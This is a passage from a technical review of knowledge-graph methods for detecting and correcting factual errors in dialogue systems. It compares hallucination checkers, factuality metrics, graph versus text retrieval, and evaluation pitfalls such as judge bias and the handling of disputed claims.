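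In one conversation, the draft credited Roald Dahl with The Time Machine and The Invisible Man, which are novels by H. G. Wells. Neural Path Hunter replaced them with The BFG and Charlie and the Chocolate Factory.

The repair was less successful overall. The researchers took 200 replies from each of three dialogue systems, all flagged by the first component. People found hallucinations in 96% to 98% of these replies before the repair and in 57% to 59% afterwards.

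The method also counts any name outside the local subgraph as a hallucination, even in a true sentence. By a similar standard, 54.8% of the human-written responses in OpenDialKG contain unsupported names. In the Mont Blanc draft, the method might replace Dickens with Paccard. The sentence would then name a real climber of Mont Blanc but still be false, because Paccard was dead by 1846.

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, checked whole claims. They had a language model extract the claims from a draft, identify the important entities, select relevant triples from Wikidata, compare them with the claims and rewrite the draft.

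Using the draft answer to choose what to look up helps when the question doesn't name the relevant entity. When asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT named Nicolas Chopin and gave the date as 17 June 1771. The system could then look up Nicolas Chopin in the graph, find 15 April 1771 and correct the date.

One correction can expose another error. In one example, the question was which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. The draft answer gave his place of death as Moscow, "the capital of the Central Federal District". The first round of checking changed Moscow to Rome, which left Rome as the capital of a Russian district. The second round changed the district to Lazio. A system should therefore recheck the draft after each revision.

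The evidence that checking a draft against the graph improves answers is thin. On 50 Mintaka questions, ChatGPT's answers exactly matched the reference 53.1% of the time with retrofitting and 48.0% of the time when ChatGPT instead received triples that the system had selected using the question, a difference of only two or three questions. Most of the failures came from choosing the wrong entities or triples, so checking an answer requires good retrieval as much as producing it does.

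### Checking triples, entities and verdicts

*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) turns the draft into a small graph. A language model extracts triples from the draft, and a smaller model estimates whether a supplied text, such as a news article, supports each one. The whole draft fails if any triple is judged unsupported. GraphEval tests faithfulness to the supplied text, since it has no stored graph to check against.

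On three sets of news summaries, this step raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points compared with giving the smaller model the whole summary. (Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to summaries with and without errors.) The step made little difference for the set whose summaries averaged 18 words, probably because there was little to split.

If one failed triple is enough to reject a draft, longer drafts are more likely to be rejected by mistake. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of good triples, with independent errors, will reject a correct draft with eight triples $1-0.95^8\approx34\%$ of the time. It is better to repair only the parts of the draft whose triples failed.

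GraphCorrect, an extension in the same paper, corrects drafts that fail the check. Depending on the test, 54% to 70% of these drafts passed after correction. However, the same checker judged them before and after, so the pass rates don't show how many errors GraphCorrect actually removed.

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) checks the entities that a question-answering system returns. A small neural network receives the question, the retrieved subgraph and the proposed answers. It passes information along the graph's links and estimates whether each answer is wrong. For "What is the capital of Australia?", it would assess the entity Canberra, not a sentence about it.

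The table compares its F1 score for detecting wrong answers with the score from marking every answer as wrong. PUGG is a set of Polish questions about Wikidata.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Call every answer wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Rejecting every answer scores well on CWQ and PUGG because over 70% of the answers there were wrong. KG-Guard's small lead over that rule on those sets understates its value, since a checker that rejects everything is useless. When the system told the language model which answers KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, the F1 score of the answers themselves rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points, mostly in the first round. This gain is a better sign of KG-Guard's value.

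KG-Guard can't recover an answer that retrieval missed, because the model tries again with the same subgraph. The researchers also trained a separate checker for each combination of language model and retrieval method, so changing either will probably mean retraining the checker.

*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026), a paper from the FEVER workshop on automated fact-checking, measures how much graph evidence helps a language model judge a claim. Two small OpenAI models judged each of 300 claims about DBpedia twice, once from the claim alone and once with the triples attached to its entities.

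| Model | Claim only | With triples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 12.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 9.33 |

The prompt with triples also included ten worked examples, so the triples may not explain the whole gain. For GPT-4.1-mini, this prompt corrected 49 verdicts but changed 21 correct ones to incorrect. It did not improve results on claims that required several linked triples, perhaps because the supplied triples were all within one step of an entity.

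The models could label a claim only as supported or refuted. GPT-4.1-mini correctly judged 93.79% of the false claims but only 69.92% of the true ones, so a system that deleted everything it refuted would lose about three in ten true claims. A third label would at least let the checker distinguish claims the graph contradicts from claims it doesn't cover. The models also cited triples for every verdict, but nobody checked by hand whether the triples justified the verdicts.

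*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested an approach that needs less computation, linking sentences in an answer to retrieved passages with similar meaning. For GPT-4, hallucinated answers scored higher on average than grounded ones. The test set probably contained only about six hallucinated GPT-4 answers, so that average is unreliable. But one of them, about cleaning a laptop keyboard, got the top score because its phrasing closely followed the passages. The phrases "first climbed in 1787" and "first climbed in 1786" are also very similar, although they contradict each other.

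### Three scores for the same answer

Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $R$ the number contradicted and $N$ the number not found. Three common measures are:

$$\text{FActScore}=\frac{S}{S+R+N}$$

$$\text{Dialogue fact score}=\frac{S}{S+R}$$

$$\text{“Not enough information” share}=\frac{N}{S+R+N}$$

A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding abstentions. The second and third measures come from Chen and colleagues, who used them to compare dialogue systems. They give no formula for the dialogue fact score, but that score and the share of claims without enough information often add up to more than 100%, so the score must exclude those claims.

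The table applies the measures to the Mont Blanc answers. For the revised versions, the guides' history counts as a source alongside the graph.

| Version | FActScore | Dialogue fact score | "Not enough information" share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 3/8 = 37.5% | 3/4 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Only the date corrected | 4/8 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Revised answer | 7/8 = 87.5% | 7/7 = 100% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
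| Revised answer without the opinion | 7/7 = 100% | 7/7 = 100% | 0/7 = 0% |

The second version gets a perfect dialogue fact score although it still places Dickens on the summit and gives France as the summit's owner. Only the 50% share indicates a problem. FActScore, by contrast, penalises a legitimate opinion, since deleting it raises the score from 87.5% to 100%. None of the measures penalises an answer for leaving out something important.

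FActScore was not designed for answers drawn from a graph that deliberately stores both sides of a dispute. Min and colleagues assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Such a graph breaks the third assumption. They tested biographies against Wikipedia because biographies contain mostly specific, objective statements. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps the same three assumptions.

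The dialogue fact score also has a weakness specific to conversation. Chen and colleagues tell their language-model checker to accept evidence from either Wikipedia or the conversation so far. If a user says that Dickens climbed Mont Blanc and the system repeats it, the checker may count the claim as supported. The checker's labels matched people's 78% of the time on 100 samples from each of two dialogue collections, so a difference of a few points between two systems may not mean much.

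### What "not found" hides

Four of the draft's eight claims are labeled "not found", and each needs different treatment. One is an opinion, one is disputed, one is true but missing from the graph, and one is made up.

A strict checker that deletes all four claims removes the invented one about Dickens, but it also removes Paradis, the view on the climb and any mention of the summit. If the checker deletes only contradicted claims, all four stay, and the user reads the invention and only France's side of the dispute. Adjusting the checker's threshold can't solve this, because the graph has no asserted triple for any of the four.

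Chen and colleagues' prompt tells the checker to answer "no enough information" for opinions and questions, and also for factual claims without direct evidence. A 50% share of this label could therefore come from a chatty system with many opinions or from one that makes things up.

In *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose propose first deciding whether a response needs fact-checking. Their example answer about microwave ovens includes the claim that microwaves can sterilise medical equipment and the opinion that they are the best kitchen appliance. Evidence could settle the claim, but it makes no sense to look for a triple that confirms the opinion. Dolci and colleagues have not yet tested their design. Its first step seems to sort whole responses, which is too coarse for a sentence that mixes different kinds of claim.

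Sorting takes the opinion and the disputed claim out of the "not found" group, but the claims about Paradis and Dickens remain. For these, Dolci and colleagues suggest estimating plausibility from how well a claim fits the rest of the graph. That would catch a claim that a restaurant climbed Mont Blanc, but probably not the claim about Dickens, a person who was alive in 1846 and could have climbed a mountain. They also suggest telling the user that the system could not verify a claim. This makes sense if the user asked about that claim, but there is no reason to volunteer an unverified story about Dickens.

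In some parts of a graph, a missing triple does show that a claim is false. If a hotel company keeps a complete list of its hotels with pools, and Hotel A isn't on it, the system can reject the claim that Hotel A has a pool. The graph's builder has to record which lists are complete. Min and colleagues' annotators sometimes made a similar judgement about Wikipedia. They labelled a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film Cleopatra as unsupported because neither Wikipedia page mentioned the other. This was reasonable because the film is well documented, but the same inference would be risky for a local restaurant.

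### Checking that attribution survives

Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chat system with web search, and classed five as subjective. In one, the system had copied a Guardian writer's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman without naming the writer. If it had named the writer, the sentence would have been an accurate report of that writer's opinion.

The checker can also lose track of who made a claim. If it splits "France says the summit is French" into "France says something" and "the summit is French", it will test whether the summit is French instead of whether France says so. GraphEval's prompt includes an instruction not to split related information into separate triples, since this could change the meaning. Atomic claims should therefore have a speaker field, like the records extracted from documents.

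For each claim that matches a disputed record, the checker should then ask:

1. Does the draft name the party that makes the claim?
2. Does the graph record that party as making exactly this claim? "Italy says the whole summit is Italian" fails, because Italy claims half.
3. Does the draft also give the other side's position?

The search has to include claims that the graph stores without asserting. The splitter also has to find claims hidden in descriptions. "Balmat and Paccard reached the French summit in 1786" includes the disputed claim that the summit is French. If the splitter extracts only the names and the date, every extracted claim will be supported and the disputed one will reach the user unchecked.

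This check should run after all other corrections, because a model that shortens a draft can easily cut "France says" as unnecessary, which turns an accurate report of a dispute back into an unqualified claim.

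## Testing whether the system works

The builder needs to find out whether the graph leads the finished system to make fewer false statements, and whether the system distinguishes undisputed facts, disputed claims and opinions. Researchers have published many tests for the first question but few for the second.

A model with a graph usually makes fewer false statements than the same model with no sources. But a builder who has the source documents could also search them directly, so the graph is worth building only if it does better than ordinary text retrieval.

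### A graph against no retrieval

In *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025) reviewed nine methods, including Reasoning on Graphs and Think-on-Graph, chosen from 103 publications. They report that adding a graph improved benchmark scores by 4% to 320%.

These are relative gains over the same model without a graph. The 320% comes from a system that answered 99.1% of a set of two-step questions correctly, so the model alone must have answered about 24% correctly. On WebQSP, adding the graph raised accuracy by 35%, from about 61% to 82.3%.

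Wagner and colleagues conclude that graphs make hallucination less likely. Their evidence mostly shows that graphs increase the number of correct answers, which can happen without any reduction in false ones. For example, a model's score rises if it used to abstain on a question and now answers it correctly. Eight of the nine methods used GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, which had much less factual knowledge than current models, and the methods' developers reported few drawbacks.

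*TRACE* (2026), which describes a conversational system that recommends public services from a directory, measures false statements more directly. As the developers added structure to the system's knowledge graph, the share of recommended services that weren't in the directory fell from 10.54% to 2.12%, averaged over several models. The more structured versions could retrieve a verified list of services that met the user's requirements, so the model was less likely to invent a service. The test compared only versions of the graph, though, and a good text search of the directory might also have helped.

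### A graph against text retrieval

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared text retrieval with several graph methods, using the same documents and the same language model to write answers. The graph methods used GPT-4o-mini to build their graphs from those documents. One passage is usually enough to answer a question in Natural Questions, while most questions in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require several. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns of numbers are F1 scores, and the other three are percentages of correct answers on MultiHop-RAG.

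| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG: all | Questions about timing | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Extracted triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

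Text retrieval did best on questions that need one passage, and HippoRAG 2 did best on those that need several. Triples alone did badly, partly because the extraction missed so much. Only about two thirds of the answer entities in the first two sets appeared in the graphs.

The last column comes closest to measuring false statements. It covers questions that the documents don't answer, so the system should abstain. The system answered anyway 4% of the time with text retrieval, 14% with HippoRAG 2 and 81% with GraphRAG's global search. HippoRAG 2 had the best overall score, but it answered these questions more than three times as often as text retrieval.

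A better graph can raise overall accuracy while making the system less likely to abstain when it should, so a builder who looks only at overall accuracy can miss the problem. Han and colleagues built the graph for GraphRAG's local search once with GPT-4o-mini and once with GPT-4o, and had the larger Llama model write the answers both times. With the GPT-4o graph, overall accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but correct abstentions fell from 88.7% to 81.1%.

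In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between simple and complex questions. They used old novels and medical guidelines as sources, and GPT-4o-mini as the model. On the novels, text retrieval and HippoRAG 2 scored about the same for simple facts (60.9 and 60.1), but HippoRAG 2 scored higher on questions that connect several facts (53.4 against 42.9). On the guidelines, HippoRAG 2 led by 1.6 points on simple facts and 3.3 on complex questions.

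Xiang and colleagues generated their questions from entities and relations they extracted from the texts, which may have favoured graph methods. But Han and colleagues found the same pattern on existing benchmarks, so the pattern probably isn't due only to how the questions were written.

Han and colleagues also ran tests with questions about long conversation records, which are closer to what a dialogue system handles. HippoRAG 2 scored 0.525, compared with 0.511 for text retrieval, but used about 3.5 times as many tokens.

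In both studies, a program extracted the graph from the documents, so the graph could lose information but not add any. Neither study tested a graph whose builder had checked the statements and labelled the disputes. The studies measured how much the graph's structure helps a search, so a labelled graph could still be worth building for its labels.

### What the structure costs

On MultiHop-RAG, preparing the documents took 135 seconds for text retrieval, 5,560 for GraphRAG and 7,702 for the method that extracts triples. GraphRAG's searches were slightly faster than text retrieval's, while the triple method's took about eight times as long.

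*Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which building graphs with a language model used 10 to 20 times the resources of ordinary text indexing. It also mentions newer methods that cut indexing time by over 77% by not extracting relations. Skipping that step is of little use here, since a dispute label needs a stated relation to attach to.

The method also affects the cost of each answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the average prompt for the novels was 879 tokens with text retrieval, 1,008 with HippoRAG 2, and about 38,700 with GraphRAG's local search. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) concludes that simple retrievers may be more practical on a tight budget, although they led to worse answers on a collection of textbooks.

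A builder can also use both GraphRAG and text retrieval. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions got a correct answer only from GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only from text retrieval. Giving the larger Llama model the results of both improved on the better single method by 6.4%. Sending each question to one method, depending on whether it required a fact or reasoning, gained only 1.1% but needed one search instead of two.

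### Facts the model hasn't learned

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on multiple-choice medical questions. A separate model queried a knowledge graph and passed the results to the model being tested. The first set of questions came from MedQA and resembled those in US medical licensing exams. The graph for this set was PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs and diseases. The second set was about drugs and diseases that the researchers had invented, so no model could have seen them in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest models.

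| Questions | Model | Alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 72.7 |
| MedQA | GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| Invented facts | GPT-4.1 nano | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| Invented facts | GPT-5.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models did no better than chance on the invented facts until they received the graph's results. A third test put 24 well-known facts and 80 invented ones in the same graph. Using the graph did not improve scores on the well-known facts, but it raised scores on the invented ones by 68 to 78 points.

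Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain the MedQA result by saying that the models had already learned what was in PrimeKG. That explanation fits GPT-5.2 well. But GPT-4.1 nano got 29% of the questions wrong and the graph barely helped, so in many of those cases the graph probably didn't return the fact that mattered. MedQA questions often describe a patient, and the model has to work out the diagnosis before any stored fact is useful. The 82% of queries that the researchers call correct are the ones that returned anything at all.

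The test with invented facts shows that a graph can supply missing knowledge, but not that it does so better than text. In a test with 40 more invented facts, placing the right passage in the prompt also gave 100% correct answers. The text method made 80 model calls for 80 questions. The graph method made 40, one to extract each fact, and looked up the answers to repeat questions without a model. A dialogue system would save fewer calls, because it still needs a model to word each reply. The researchers' email addresses are at Samyama, which makes the graph database they used, so their negative result on MedQA is more persuasive than their favourable comparison of model calls.

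Another test used 13 real drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. The models still answered about 84% of the questions correctly without the graph, because a drug's name often indicates its use. For example, a name ending in "-penem" suggests an antibiotic. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, for which the models answered correctly once in 12 attempts. A recent approval date therefore doesn't prove that a model can't answer, and a builder should check by asking the model without the graph.

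### What can spoil a comparison

If the model can answer most of the test questions without the graph, adding the graph can't raise the score by much, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model used it. Public benchmarks about famous people and places have this problem. A test for a private graph should include questions about facts in that graph that the model gets wrong without it.

A system can score higher with a graph only because its prompt also changed. Amamou and colleagues tested questions that require combining several documents. When all the documents were relevant, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% from text and 79.8% from a graph with nearly the same prompt. It scored 87.9% from the graph with a prompt the researchers wrote for the task, but they didn't try a matching prompt with the text, so the gain of almost six points over text may come from the prompt. For GPT-3.5, the graph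 raised accuracy from 55% to 83.8% with nearly the same prompt, which is much better evidence for the graph. Canedo withdrew a conclusion because of a similar difference in instructions.

Weak baselines are common too. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on simple questions about novels, text retrieval found 61.4% of the necessary evidence, which rose to 83.2% when a second model reranked the passages. A graph method that beats text retrieval without reranking may therefore not beat it with reranking. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) reports that graph methods didn't consistently beat even BM25, a keyword-ranking formula from the 1990s, on documents that mix text and images. Text search also improves with every new embedding model, as Tang and colleagues point out, so graph methods have to beat a stronger baseline over time.

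Many of the most impressive results for graphs come from tests in which another language model picks the better of two answers. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, had such a judge compare two sets of answers from the same graph method, LightRAG. Neither set should have won by much, but the judge preferred one 90% of the time because its answers came first in the prompt and were longer.

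The order in which the answers were presented could alone shift win rates by over 30 points. Even after controlling for order, a length difference of only 25 tokens, in answers of about 200, produced a gap of more than 50 points in favour of the longer answer. Repeating a comparison could also change the winner.

LightRAG's developers reported that it beat text retrieval on 66.7% of questions about agriculture. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison with answers of matched length, showing each answer first in turn, LightRAG's win rate fell to 39%. Part of that drop came from allowing ties, which the original test didn't, but text retrieval still won slightly more often than LightRAG.

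Han and colleagues found that the order of the answers affected the newer judge, GPT-5.4, less than it affected GPT-4o, but still had an effect. *TRIAGE* (2026) also raises the concern that a judge may favour answers from its own model family.

The questions can also be poor. Zeng and colleagues show that a common method, which generates questions from the beginnings and ends of documents, produced "How do J.K. Rowling and Rick Riordan differ in their writing styles?" as a question about a Harry Potter novel. The answer isn't in the novel, so a win on that question isn't evidence of better retrieval.

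Small samples mislead too. In a pilot with eight questions, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru saw the graph help weak models and harm strong ones, but the effect disappeared with 200 questions.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

To keep facts and opinions apart in a conversation, a model has to distinguish what a user believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2025) tested 15 models on this. Its 13,000 questions come from putting 500 true sentences, and a slightly altered false version of each, into 13 templates. One false version, for example, moves the invention of the QR code from Japan to the UK.

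One template was "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The correct answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. The models answered yes 92.1% of the time when *p* was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When somebody else held the false belief, they answered correctly 80.7% of the time. In one example, a user said they believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether the user believed this.

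Those models are old now, but Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found the same weakness in ten newer open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They also found a likely cause. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses checked whether the claim was true, which wasn't the question. When the claim was false, those responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for responses that didn't check.

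Telling the models not to check the claim raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think". Telling them to check it lowered accuracy to 37.2%. So the models could often do the task but were answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim tested only single messages and did not test any leading closed models.

The dialogue graph records what users have said. If a user says that Mont Blanc's summit is Italian, a model that checks facts while extracting the claim may record a belief the user didn't express. The system should extract the claim in one step and check it in another. It shouldn't have a general instruction not to check facts, because that would also suppress useful corrections.

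Suzgun and colleagues chose sentences that were clearly true or false, so their test can't show whether a model recognises a disputed claim. Even clear sentences can go out of date. One of their false statements was that English is the official language of the US, which an executive order made true in March 2025.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes a benchmark with a label for conflicting evidence. Models chose "refuted" too often on this benchmark, which suggests that they may treat some disputed claims as false.

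*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on about 3,000 political questions, with separate scores for sources, factual accuracy and neutrality. The models had different weaknesses, which a single score would have hidden. But the factual score marks a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and counts legitimately disputed claims as true. The disputed claim "The summit of Mont Blanc is in France" would therefore pass. The neutrality score, which measures political slant, might or might not flag it.

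### A test set for the three kinds of statement

A builder will need a test based on the system's own graph. *DeflectBench* (2026), which studies fallacious arguments by language models, offers a useful pattern for choosing the test items. Its 80 claims fall into four groups: true claims, false claims, contested claims, and opinions that nearly everyone shares. The builder will need to score the last group separately, because a system should affirm those opinions plainly.

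The builder could prepare and run the test like this:

1. Choose items from the graph and from real conversations. Have people label them with the decision procedure, without seeing the system's answers, and record the date.
2. Put some items in full questions and others in conversations with pronouns, false assumptions or a user's stated belief. Add questions that the graph can't answer, and some with altered triples, as in GRACE.
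3. Keep part of the set away from anyone who adjusts the prompts.
4. Run the same model with no retrieval, with text retrieval and with the graph. Use the same wording rules and similar token limits, and record the cost and delay.
5. Add a version in which text retrieval searches the graph's records written out as sentences, with their sources and dispute labels.

The fifth step separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the graph structure. If only the graph version has the label "disputed claim", it will probably handle disputes better, but a labelled list of sentences might do just as well.

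An answer passes if its content is right and its wording suits the kind of statement. It should state facts plainly, attribute disputed claims, and mark contested opinions as views. If a model does the scoring, it should receive a reference answer and a label for the kind of statement, and score one reply at a time. People should check a sample of its scores for each kind, because a model that scores dates reliably may be poor at recognising one-sided accounts. For longer replies, each claim can also be scored separately.

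### Scoring 1,000 answers

Suppose the test has 600 undisputed facts, 250 disputed claims and 150 contested opinions. System A asserts everything as fact. System B tries to distinguish the three kinds but is too cautious. For simplicity, both always get the facts right, so they can only err in how they present a statement. All the numbers are invented, and the correct treatment is in bold.

| System and items | Asserts as fact | Sets out a disagreement | Marks as a view | Abstains |
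|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 600 facts | **600** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: 250 disputed claims | 250 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| A: 150 opinions | 150 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| B: 600 facts | **330** | 210 | 0 | 60 |
| B: 250 disputed claims | 60 | **165** | 5 | 20 |
| B: 150 opinions | 15 | 20 | **105** | 10 |

Both systems are right on 600 of the 1,000 items, or 60%. System A reaches this score without distinguishing between facts, disputed claims and opinions, and is wrong on every disputed claim and opinion. System B is right on 55% of the facts, 66% of the disputed claims and 70% of the opinions.

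Their errors would affect users differently. System A shows false certainty on all 400 items that aren't undisputed facts, while B does so on 75 (19%). But B invents a disagreement about 210 of the 600 facts (35%), which A never does. When A asserts something, it is an undisputed fact 60% of the time, compared with 81% (330 of 405) for B.

Averaging the three rates gives 33% for A and 64% for B. The average shows that A ignores two of the kinds, but not that B tends to cast doubt on facts. A builder who saw only the average might release a system that tells users historians disagree about when the Titanic sailed.

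The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If 95% of real questions were about undisputed facts, 3% about disputed claims and 2% about opinions, A would score 95% and B about 56%, although neither system had changed. With a separate rate for each kind of question, the builder can calculate the overall score for any mix. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) does something similar, analysing models' fact-checking errors partly by whether a claim is presented as a fact or an opinion.

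Separate rates also show when an update makes the system worse on one kind of claim. Suppose a new prompt makes B right on 30 more facts and wrong on 25 more disputed claims. The overall score rises from 60% to 60.5%, while accuracy on disputed claims drops from 66% to 56%. The builder can set a minimum accuracy for each kind before testing and reject any version that falls below either minimum.

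The smaller groups need enough items for this to work. With 150 opinions and a rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a change of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Halving the margin would take about 600 opinions.
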